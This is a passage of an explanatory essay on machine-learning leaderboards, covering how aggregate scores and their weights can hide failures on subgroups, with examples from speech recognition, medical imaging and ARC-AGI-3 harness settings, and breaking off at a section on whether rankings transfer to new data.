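# Machine-learning leaderboards and what a single score hides about generalisation and failure

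## What is a leaderboard, and what does its score measure?

A machine-learning leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their score on a shared test. A model is a program that has learned from examples to do a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or transcribing speech. The test and the rule for marking it make up a benchmark. Researchers use leaderboards to decide which methods to build on, and buyers use them to choose between products. The ranking is usually based on an aggregate score, which averages results over many examples, tasks or metrics into one number. Critics complain that the average hides where a model fails and how it will behave on new data. Defenders reply that models often keep their order on new data even when their scores change.

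### The score as an estimate

Developers start with a collection of examples, each with an input and a correct answer (the label), and split it into training data and test data. The model learns from the training data. The developers hold out the test data until training is finished, because a model could score perfectly on its training examples just by memorising them. Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that "Anything goes on the training set", so the strict rules apply only to the test data.

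A metric then turns each answer into a number. The simplest metric assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one, so the average is the error rate. The usual version of MNIST, a 1998 benchmark of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images. *fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) reprints its leaderboard as it stood in February 1999. A plain linear classifier had a test error of 12.0%, or 1,200 misread digits, and the best neural network had 0.7%, or about 70.

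In general, for a model *f*, a test set of *n* examples with inputs *x* and labels *y*, and a cost or loss ℓ for each answer, the score is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Nobody needs those particular 10,000 digits read, of course. The quantity of interest is the average loss on new examples from the same source, which statisticians write as an expectation over a distribution *P*:

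$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell\big(f(X),\, Y\big)\big]$$

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) call the first quantity the empirical error and the second the expected error, and they give three conditions for using the first to estimate the second. The test data must be independent of the model, the test examples must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough examples for the average to stabilise.

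A test can lose its independence even if none of its examples leak into the training data. A team that submits repeatedly learns which changes raise its score, and so fits its model to the test without seeing it. Netflix planned for this when it offered a million dollars in 2006 for better predictions of film ratings. It kept about three million ratings secret, used half of them for a running leaderboard and saved the other half to pick the winner. The precaution was sensible, given that the contest drew 44,014 submissions. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests for AI systems, similarly publish top scores only for task sets that they keep partly or fully private.

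The condition about a single distribution matters more for what follows, because it ties the score to one *P*. MNIST's digits, for example, come from an older collection in which, as Barocas and colleagues recount, two thousand Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and five hundred high-school students wrote the test digits. For a model trained on the employees' digits, the students' digits are out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning test data from a different source than the training data. MNIST's creators shuffled the two groups together before splitting them again, which made the test in-distribution (ID), meaning that training and test digits came from the same mixture. Both splits are valid, and a developer could have reported either result as "accuracy on handwritten digits", but the old split estimates error on students' handwriting and the new one estimates error on a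 mixture of students' and employees' handwriting.

### Why researchers adopted a shared score

The method predates most of the field's other practices. In 1959 Bill Highleyman set out many of its principles in a doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and posted his dataset to other researchers. Few people followed him at the time. For decades, artificial intelligence researchers relied on large promises and demonstrations. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". By the mid-1980s many funding agencies had lost patience and were reluctant to pay for AI at all.

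Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had the National Institute of Standards and Technology prepare shared speech datasets and judged the projects in his programme by their recognition scores on them. One result was TIMIT, first released on CD-ROM in December 1988, with 6,300 utterances from 630 speakers and the now familiar division into training and test data. The linguist Kenneth Church later wrote that the arrangement made the programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof", because a funder who knew nothing about acoustics could still see whether the error rate had gone down.

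*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes the three parts of the "common task" method: public training data, a set of competitors with the same prediction problem, and a referee who scores their entries. Before it was introduced, two laboratories that used different data and scored results differently had no good way to tell whose system worked better. The US face-recognition programme FERET, which began in 1993, had to solve this problem because few earlier algorithms had results on a common database. The common task method also changed researchers' daily work. By Church's account, those who had first objected to a test twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

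Outsiders could also compete because everyone used the same score. A graduate student could download a dataset from the repository that the University of California, Irvine, opened in 1987 and compare the result with everyone else's. The Netflix contest drew 5,169 teams. In structural biology, the CASP challenge has compared predictions of protein structure since 1994. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis's model outperformed earlier methods there by so much that the two shared in a Nobel Prize in 2024. Their advance probably would not have convinced biologists so quickly without a test designed by other people.

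Later benchmarks became larger and then began to test broader abilities. In the ImageNet competition, held yearly from 2010 to 2017, models sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, and it became the main test for deep learning. GLUE and SuperGLUE, from the late 2010s, combined results from several language tasks into one score and presented it as a measure of general language understanding. LMArena ranks chatbots by the votes of users who compare two replies, without an answer key. Benchmarks for agents, such as SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, give a model tools and check whether it completed the task.

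### Averaging over examples and averaging over tasks

With one task, the average over examples is the natural score. With several, somebody has to decide how much each task counts, and the formula above gives no help. A current case is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category supplies a quarter of the total. The index is thus a weighted sum of task scores *s*, with weights *w* that add up to one:

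$$S(f) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s_k(f)$$

The nine evaluations contain 5,156 questions and tasks, spread very unevenly among them. If every item counted equally, the index would mostly measure factual recall.

| Evaluation | Items | Weight in the index | Weight if every item counted equally | Index points per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 3,000 | 15% | 58% | 0.005 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | 10% | 19% | 0.01 |
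| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 100 | 5% | 2% | 0.05 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 40 | 10% | 0.8% | 0.25 |

One CritPt problem therefore moves the index as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. That weighting may well be right, since a hard physics problem could be more informative about a model than a question of fact. But it is a judgement about importance, which more test data could not confirm or refute.

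The largest knowledge-work evaluation, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating rather than an error rate. Elo ratings are the kind of number chess federations compute from wins and losses. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluation has a weight of 15%, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. With a different divisor, the same gain would add more or less.

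Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of these results, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions, with an overall score of 26.0. That overall score would be a poor guide for someone choosing a model for either office work or laboratory work. Each reader could replace the publisher's weights with target weights, which are the share that each part of the test would have in the reader's intended use. Artificial Analysis itself does a version of this in its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. Its index for finance and accounting gives AA-Briefcase 30%, double its weight in the general index. The company bases such weights on how often each capability appears in the real tasks of a profession.

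### Slices, scenarios and stress tests

An evaluator can also score parts of the test separately instead of changing the weights. A slice is a subset of existing test data whose members share a property. For example, the Adult dataset is used to predict whether a person in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. A standard logistic regression model gets about 85% of cases right overall but, as Barocas and colleagues report, nearly 93% of the women, so its accuracy on men must be below 85%. Slice scores need as much care to interpret as the total. The model is more accurate on women because almost all of them earned less than the cutoff, so a model that nearly always predicts "less" for women is nearly always right.

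Slices can only divide up what the test set already contains. TIMIT's speakers were native speakers of American English, most of them employees of Texas Instruments. Its makers also recorded some people with foreign accents but left them off the CD-ROM. Suppose a company wants speech recognition for a helpline whose callers mostly learned English as adults. A described condition of use like this is called a scenario. No slice of TIMIT matches it, so the company would have to collect new recordings. If it gathered heavily accented sentences to find out whether accent breaks the system, that would be a stress test, a test on inputs selected or built to probe one named condition or weakness. The stress test might show that accents cause trouble without showing how often callers would meet it. To estimate that, the company also needs target weights, which here means how common such accents are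 among its callers.

Any of these tests may put the models in a new order. Rank correlation measures how far two orders agree, from 1 for identical rankings to -1 for exactly reversed ones. Spearman's version, rho, uses the difference *d* between each model's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five models finish A, B, C, D, E on one test and B, A, C, D, E on another. Two models have each moved one place, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and Spearman's rho is 1 - 12/120 = 0.9. Kendall's tau compares pairs of models. Nine of the ten pairs keep their order and one flips, so tau is (9 - 1)/10 = 0.8. Both figures suggest strong agreement, even though the winner has changed. Swapping D and E instead would have given the same figures. Whether 0.9 is reassuring therefore depends on whether the reader is interested in the overall ranking or the top model.

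### What people conclude from a first place

The most modest claim a top rank can support is that the system did best on this test, which is true if the test was marked correctly. If Freiesleben and Zezulka's three conditions hold, the claim extends to new examples from the same source, though the finite sample leaves some uncertainty.

A buyer usually wants to hear that the system will also do best on another dataset or in another hospital. That involves a different *P*, and the expected error on one distribution cannot be inferred from the expected error on another alone. The claim may still be true, and defenders of leaderboards rest much of their case on it, but the evidence has to come from tests on other data.

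Press releases tend to go further and conclude that the system has more of some ability, such as language understanding or intelligence. This is a claim about a construct, a psychologist's word for an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that a test is supposed to reveal. Its condition is construct validity: the test must represent the ability well enough for a higher score to mean more of it. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the requirement as a small piece of logic,

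$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where *M(F)* stands for the measured scores of a set of models, *A* for further assumptions and *I* for the inference someone wants to draw. On this view validity belongs to the interpretation of a score. The same leaderboard can be valid grounds for one conclusion and worthless for another.

A four-step procedure adapted from educational testing can be used to check what a score supports: define the intended inference, specify the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. The Artificial Analysis index is a fair test case because the company calls it "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence". "Model A is more intelligent than model B" fails at the first step because it doesn't specify what the intelligence is for. "Model A does professional work in English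 better than model B" is specific enough to check. It requires the index's nine evaluations to resemble such work and their weights to reflect the mix of tasks involved. An evaluator could look for evidence by trying other weights or other tests of the same work. Artificial Analysis largely takes the final step itself by describing the index as primarily text-based and English-language and measuring other languages separately, so first place on the index is not evidence that a model performs well in Yoruba.

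Raji and colleagues are more pessimistic. They compare benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, in rooms as arbitrary as the Carrot Room. Their main point is that the builders of ImageNet and GLUE chose tasks that were within reach instead of deriving them from a theory of vision or language. ImageNet's 1,000 classes support this, since 118 are breeds of dog and only three (groom, baseball player and scuba diver) are kinds of person. ImageNet includes so many dogs because computer-vision researchers at the time wanted to make progress on classes that look alike. A rise in the ImageNet score may therefore partly reflect greater skill at telling dog breeds apart, which is much narrower than a general improvement in vision.

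Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can embody a general ability, which seems to claim more than the examples prove. Psychologists also test broad attributes with a finite number of questions, and they argue about validity case by case. The examples do establish that when the stated target is "understanding", whoever announces the result must argue that the test measures it. The shared tests of the 1980s hardly needed such an argument, because a test of speech recognition looked much like the job of recognising speech.

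### The thing on the leaderboard

The entry on a leaderboard is often more than a model, so it can be unclear what did best. When a language model works as an agent, it runs inside a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control program that pass it information and carry out its actions. A scaffold is also commonly called a harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software that sets which tools a model can use and what it remembers between requests.

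ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how large the effect can be. It puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games, all of which people can solve, and gives it no instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which, The Decoder reports, discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the same model performed when the company kept its reasoning from step to step and condensed older context instead of cutting it off. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs one standard setup without provider-specific settings.

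Both are right, I-would-say-so arguments aside, and ARC Prize has since come round to publishing both kinds of result.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for the model, released in September 2026, at each of six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

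| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the effort setting moves the score by 45 points in the Standard harness and by about three with the adapter. The order of the settings also changes, with "max" first in one column and "high" first in the other. Spearman's rho between the columns is roughly 0.72, although the adapter scores are so close that their order may mean little. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

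The gap persisted in the next version. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only with a provider adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Comparing models from different companies under equal conditions requires the Standard harness, while the adapter score is more useful to someone who will run the model with its provider's own memory features. Comparing one company's adapter score with another's standard score is not useful for either purpose. Even the 100% score does not settle the claim about the model's ability. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had announced the era of artificial general intelligence based on the earlier 99.9%. ARC Prize, which built the test, called that result meaningful progress but declined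 to call the model a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the outside world.

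## How can an average hide where a model fails?

An average over a test set is also an average over its slices. Sort the *n* test examples into slices, with *n<sub>k</sub>* examples in slice *k*, and let *a<sub>k</sub>* be a model's accuracy on that slice. Its overall accuracy is then

$$S(f) = \sum_{k} w_k \, a_k(f), \qquad w_k = \frac{n_k}{n}$$

An average over a test set is a weighted sum, like the Artificial Analysis index, but often nobody chose the weights. Each slice's weight is the share of the examples it happened to have when the data was collected. Failures in a slice can therefore lower the score by no more than that share, so a model that fails on every example in a slice with 5% of the test can still score 95%.

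### A lead that depends on the weights

Suppose a bank tests two speech-recognition models for its telephone line on three kinds of call. Each score is the percentage of calls that a model transcribes correctly, and each weight is the share of all calls that the bank expects to be of that kind.

| Scenario | Weight | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 80% | 95 | 91 | +4 |
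| Street noise | 15% | 80 | 82 | -2 |
| Strong accent | 5% | 40 | 80 | -40 |
| **Score with these weights** | | **90.0** | **89.1** | **+0.9** |
| **Score with equal weights** | | **71.7** | **84.3** | **-12.7** |

A's winning total is 0.80 × 95 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.05 × 40 = 90.0. With equal weights, B wins easily. Both totals are correct, but the first estimates how many of the bank's calls will go well, while the equal-weight total estimates how well a model does in a typical scenario, however rare.

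In 10,000 calls, A fails on 1,000 and B on 1,090, but A fails on 300 of the 500 accented calls and B on only 100. If each failed call costs the bank the same, A is the better purchase. If a failed call from an accented speaker costs 1.45 times as much as any other, perhaps because those callers have no easy alternative, the two models are equally good, and above that ratio B is better. So a reader who disagrees with the ranking may have a different mix of calls in mind, or may agree about the mix but care more about certain failures.

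### How far do the weights have to move?

The bank's forecast of its own calls is bound to be a little off, so it would like to know how large an error would change the winner. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, defines a quantity for this, the sign-flip radius. Write *d<sub>k</sub>* for A's lead over B in slice *k*. The radius is the smallest total change from the current weights *w* to new weights *v* that removes A's overall lead:

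$$\rho = \min_{v} \sum_k |v_k - w_k| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k v_k d_k \le 0, \quad v_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k v_k = 1$$

The smallest change in weights that removes A's lead moves weight from the slice where A is furthest ahead to the slice where it is furthest behind. In the example, A leads by 4 points in quiet rooms and trails by 40 on strong accents, so each percentage point of weight moved from quiet rooms to strong accents reduces its overall lead by 0.44 points. Removing the 0.9-point lead therefore takes a shift of 0.9/0.44, or about 2.05 percentage points. If accented callers make up 7.05% of the total instead of 5%, the models tie at 88.9. The radius is 0.041, twice the weight moved, because the formula counts both the weight removed from one slice and the weight added to the other.

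Street noise, the other slice that B wins, matters much less, because 15 points of weight would have to move there from quiet rooms to produce a tie. These margins are more useful to the bank than either total, because they show that it could be badly wrong about traffic noise and still buy the right model, but needs to know its share of accented callers to within two points.

Huang notes that the radius is a distance and has no probabilistic interpretation. A small radius means that a small change in the weights would be enough to reverse the ranking, and the bank has to judge how likely that change is from what it knows about its customers. By default, Huang also disregards leads of less than two points, so A's lead of 0.9 points does not count as a practical one. For B to lead by two points, accented calls would have to rise to 11.6% of the total. When Huang applied the wider procedure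 to public leaderboards for AI agents, statistical uncertainty left close comparisons unresolved more often than new weights reversed them.

If A is ahead in every slice, no reweighting can change the winner. Each *d<sub>k</sub>* is positive, so their weighted average is positive too, and it always lies between the smallest lead and the largest. For example, if A scored 95, 83 and 81 and B scored 91, 82 and 80, A's overall lead could be anything from 1 to 4 points, depending on the weights. Huang defines the radius as infinite in such cases.

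That guarantee holds only for the slices someone has defined, since each slice score is itself an average. Suppose a tenth of the quiet-room calls come from children. A could get every adult call and half of the children's calls right, for a slice score of 95. B could get 91.1% of the adults' calls and 90% of the children's right, for a score of 91. A still wins the slice, although B is much better for children. If the children's calls become a fourth slice, a radius that was infinite over three slices can become small.

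### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

The best-known examples of failures hidden in unlabelled subgroups come from radiology. A diagnostic label usually covers several different things. "Lung cancer", for instance, includes solid and subsolid tumours, which look different on a scan. If the dataset records only the broad label, nobody can score a model on each type separately, and the common types largely determine the overall score. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

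To measure how an average can hide failures, Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, added finer labels to test sets for existing tasks. One was a set of pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, on which a neural network had found 98.1% of the 643 hip fractures. It found 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures and 90.0% of the 38 fractures he labelled subtle. These rates are still high, but by these percentages the network missed about a dozen fractures in all, and about seven of those were cervical, although cervical fractures were only an eighth of the total.

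The more serious case involved ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest films from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed a published model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner then labelled each pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and the team scored the two groups separately. They used the AUC, the chance that a model gives a random film with the condition a higher score than a random film without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

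| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of flagged films that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | |
| With a chest drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain (20% of cases) | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The drain is a spurious correlation: it helps a model to guess the label on this dataset, and it is useless for finding a collapsed lung that no doctor has treated. Untreated cases are also the dangerous ones. In terms of the weighted sum, the test gave 80% of the weight to patients whose doctors already knew the diagnosis, whereas a hospital buying a detector would put nearly all of it on the rest. For that hospital the relevant figure is close to 0.77. (The three AUCs do not quite fit together. If they shared one set of films without the condition, the overall figure would be an 80/20 average of the other two, about 0.91. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is too large for this to matter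 much.)

Poor performance on a hidden slice is not always dangerous. In MURA, a collection of X-rays of bones and joints labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", the same team measured an AUC of 0.98 for films showing metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. They thought the low figure was unlikely to matter to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or surprising finding. The low figure was also partly due to the labels, as only 60% of the degenerative cases were labelled abnormal.

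Later work on chest drains is mixed. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) reports a more extreme version of the 2019 result for small pneumothoraces. When the researchers had trained only a simple classifier on top of each fixed model, most of the models did well on films with a drain, but none did better than guessing on films without one. But in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), classifiers built the same way on MedCLIP, a medical image model, had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, on a version of the collection Oakden-Rayner used. The 2019 result is therefore evidence of what an average can conceal, but a poor estimate of how much any particular chest model depends on drains.

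*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* lists evaluation on subsets as an important requirement for clinical approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. But it can be hard to know which subsets to check. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the information that developers have about their patients. In a mammography study, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, neither race nor breast density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities. Architectural distortion, a pattern in the tissue itself, raised the risk even after the researchers adjusted for race, age and density. A hospital that checked only demographic subsets would have missed this problem.

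### The case for publishing every result

If outsiders could see a model's result on each test example, they could try their own slices. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*, build a general proposal on this. Their argument has roughly four premises:

- To decide where an AI system is safe to use, people need to predict how it will perform in particular situations.
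- An aggregate score depends on the mix of test cases as well as on the system, so it is a poor basis for such predictions.
- Looking behind the aggregate requires the result on each case, and researchers rarely publish those.
- Recreating the results costs more and more as systems and benchmarks grow.

They conclude that researchers should break scores down by features that might affect performance and release the result for every instance, along with its labels and annotations.

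An average score depends on the mix of cases in the test. Burnell and colleagues' main example is Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of a program that classified faces as male or female. The program was 90% accurate overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Burnell and colleagues point out that the same program would have scored much higher on a test with only light-skinned faces. They also describe an AI system that was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer but missed cancers that all six had found. A clinic that saw only the average scores would not know that the system and the radiologists complement each other.

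An accuracy of 90% is a good forecast for a case drawn at random from the test's mix of cases. It fails when somebody already knows something about the case, such as that the caller has a strong accent, because the overall score gives the same forecast for every case.

It is also unclear how much people's predictions would improve with more detail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites an experiment by Carlini in which people predicted only marginally better than chance when GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would succeed. Publishing thousands of individual results probably won't fix that by itself, but developers can use such records to train a second program, called an assessor, to estimate whether a model will succeed on a case before the model sees it. *PredictaBoard* (2025) provides instance-level results for training assessors and proposes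 ranking each language model together with its assessor, so that a model could rank higher for being predictable as well as for being accurate.

Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that found full evaluation results in only 4% of papers at leading AI venues. The situation has improved somewhat since then. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format and a public database that held more than 200,000 aggregate results in May 2026. Answers to individual questions go into an optional companion file, and the team still describes standardised data of this kind as rare. A separate archive, OpenEval, holds 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 test items. Its creators argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) that researchers should release standardised item-level data by default.

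An average score can hide a problem that nobody suspects. In one analysis, they sorted 1,000 questions from a test of basic deduction by which models got them right. A typical question states, among other facts, that sheep are afraid of mice and that Jessica is a sheep, then asks what one of the animals is afraid of. If the test measured deduction, we wouldn't expect the questions to group by the animal in the answer, but three clusters appeared. One consisted entirely of questions with the answer "sheep", another almost entirely of "wolf" questions, and the third of "mouse" and "cat" questions plus six "wolf" questions. Part of the difference between models was apparently a tendency to name certain animals.

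The OpenEval team answers two objections. The first is that published test items can leak into training data. The team replies that organisers can hold some items back, restrict access or delay release, and that a public record of items helps developers filter them out. This seems right for a benchmark close to retirement, but it is less convincing for one like ARC-AGI, which depends on private tasks. Organisers of a private test could still publish scores by slice, though outsiders would be limited to the slices the organisers chose. The second objection is the extra work. The team's reply to this is stronger, because every evaluation already produces the individual results and the effort goes into formatting and checking them. Burnell and colleagues concede that annotating each instance with features worth slicing by takes further work.

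Individual results are also harder to reproduce than totals. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, Stanford University's evaluation suite for language models, and compared their records with the official ones. On one factual benchmark, about 92% of the individual scores matched. On another, no scores could be compared because the rows were in a different order, so the same selection procedure picked different examples. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) likewise reports that two evaluation programs often agreed on the general direction of results but disagreed on many single answers. A pattern over several hundred instances is therefore much better evidence than a published failure on one instance, which may be a quirk of the software.

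### Whose interests does a rank serve?

Releasing more data would let a user see where a model fails, but the ranking itself would still not reflect what that user wants. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) criticise leaderboards for this in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*. They borrow the concept of utility from economics, where it means the benefit a consumer gets from a good, and treat both the leaderboard and the people who use models as consumers. They admit that this is unorthodox, but it lets them compare what the leaderboard rewards with what users value.

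They observe that a leaderboard rewards only rank, which usually depends only on accuracy. People who use language models also want accuracy, but each prediction takes money, time and energy, and users suffer when a model is brittle or unfair. Their priorities also differ, so a programmer of multiplayer games will give up more accuracy for speed than a researcher will. No single ranking can therefore suit everyone, and a ranking based on accuracy alone suits a given user only if the other properties happen to align with accuracy.

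A model's rank can differ from its usefulness in three ways. The most obvious is that leaderboards have ignored cost. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, led several rankings even though it was too large for most researchers to reproduce. Second, a model that copes better with unfamiliar data doesn't rank higher if the test contains none. Third, rankings undervalue small improvements. Suppose that on some task a simple word-counting method scores 78%, an older neural network 81% and the leading model 92%. A light, cheap model that scored 85% would be valuable to many people, but the ranking gives nobody a reason to build it because it wouldn't reach first place.

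Does a rank match a user's interests only by accident, then? That is stronger than the argument supports. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky themselves assume that more accuracy never makes a user worse off, so rank and interest agree whenever two models are alike in everything else. They come apart when the models differ in something the ranking leaves out. For a user who values accuracy *a* and dislikes cost *c*, one simple form of utility is

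$$u = a - \lambda c$$

where λ is the number of accuracy points the user would give up to save one unit of cost. If model A from the telephone example cost one cent more per call than model B, its lead of 0.9 points would satisfy only a bank with λ below 0.9 points per cent. The match is systematic for users who care little about cost and unreliable for the rest.

They also concede that people built cheaper models without encouragement from leaderboards. DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, was 40% smaller and 60% faster, and kept 97% of its language understanding. The incentive was to lower users' bills. This weakens the argument that leaderboards stop people from building useful models, but not the argument that they make such models hard to find.

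They propose publishing the missing statistics and letting users set their own weights and filter out models that fail a requirement, which would in effect give each user a personal leaderboard. Some of these statistics are now available. ARC Prize reports the cost of a run beside its score, and Batzner and colleagues used published costs to show that two agent programs running the same model, GPT-5.4, reached the same accuracy on one benchmark at different costs. But coverage is still poor. Across the 31 reporting formats in Batzner and colleagues' database, an average of 3% of records give the model's number of parameters, the most basic measure of its size.

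### What a single selection rule leaves out

Researchers and funders choose among ideas as well as among finished models, and they often use the same scores to do it. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this has a cost no leaderboard could display. They take a term from biology, exaptation, for a trait that evolved for one function and later became important for another. Their reasoning runs as follows:

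- Ideas in science sometimes turn out to be valuable for a purpose their inventors did not foresee.
- For that to happen, the idea has to survive a period in which it looks uncompetitive.
- When one selection rule dominates a field, work that scores badly under it loses publications, money and people.
- So a field organised around benchmarks will lose some ideas that it would later have needed.

They call this loss an exaptation tax. One of their examples is the LSTM, a kind of neural network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. The field was turning to support vector machines, which did better on the benchmarks of the time, and the paper gathered citations slowly for years before the method went into voice assistants. Another example is backpropagation, the procedure for training neural networks. Its mathematical core appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors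 that did not mention neural networks.

Lotfi and colleagues add that the drawbacks of selecting papers by benchmark score are growing. A benchmark works well when the task has a clear right answer, such as whether a photograph contains a bird. Researchers now also want systems to be safe, interpretable and aligned with human values, but they haven't agreed on what any of these requires. If they select papers using an early measure of safety, they may get very good at improving that measure and stop looking for a better one. Lotfi and colleagues therefore propose that journals and conferences use several scoring rules side by side and accept the best papers under each, choose partly at random among near-equal submissions, and reserve some venues for work that has no comparable score.

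The general point about omission is hard to dispute, but the size of the tax is unknown. Every idea that Lotfi and colleagues use as an example eventually succeeded, so the examples show at most that ideas were delayed, and nobody can list the ideas that were lost. They concede this and compare the case to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which ones will prove essential. But conservationists can at least count the species that disappear. The closest equivalent they offer is a finding that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening, and they accept that computing costs and the role of large companies also contributed to this.

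They date the benchmark era from 1987, but neural networks had already been through an AI winter, a collapse of funding and interest, in the 1970s. Researchers neglected promising ideas then too, without any leaderboard to guide them. To support their argument, they would need to compare how many such ideas are neglected under benchmarks with how many were neglected under the judgement of senior scientists, and they do not. The proposal to run several rules at once still holds up fairly well, because it is only a way to hedge between them.

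### Does every choice need a summary anyway?

A bank that accepts all these complaints still has to choose A or B for its telephone line, and a table of slice scores is not enough to determine which. A defender of aggregate scores can reply that any consistent ranking of a finite list of options can be written as one number per option, so a critic who rejects the published average will end up using some other summary. One such summary is each model's score on its worst slice, which favours B by 80 to 40.

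A buyer needs a summary when choosing a model, but the publisher doesn't have to compute it with its own weights and discard the scores for each slice of the test. Anyone with the slice scores can compute a total using any weights, which isn't possible from the publisher's total alone because the slice scores can't be recovered from it. This loss of detail limits even careful work such as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale using average scores because results on single questions are missing for many of them. Its authors acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight in their method, even if all the answers stayed the same.

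Some choices also need no total. If one model is ahead in every slice that matters, the weights are irrelevant. If the bank's rule is that no group of callers may fall below 60%, A is ruled out whatever its average. The bank also may not have to choose a single model. If it can tell at the start of a call which scenario applies, it could send quiet-room calls to A and the others to B, and score 0.80 × 95 + 0.15 × 82 + 0.05 × 80 = 92.3, which is better than either model alone. The two totals, 90.0 and 89.1, don't show that this is possible.

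The case for a single score is strongest in public contests. Developers who can choose what to report will pick the slices of the test data where their model looks good, and with forty slices, almost any model will come first in one of them. Small slices make this easier because luck affects their scores more. Developers lose that choice when the organisers fix the weights of a total score before the test. This was much of the reason a single error rate appealed to the funders of speech recognition in the 1980s, and organisers can keep a fixed total while publishing the slice scores alongside it.

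## Do rankings on one test set carry over to new data?

Ranking models by their average score can be useful even though an average hides failures. If the model that leads on one test set usually leads on the next, someone who only wants the best model available can pick the top one without knowing its weaknesses. Most of the evidence that rankings carry over comes from image classifiers built between about 2012 and 2021. That evidence is old, but the experiments were unusually thorough.

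### A second test set for ImageNet

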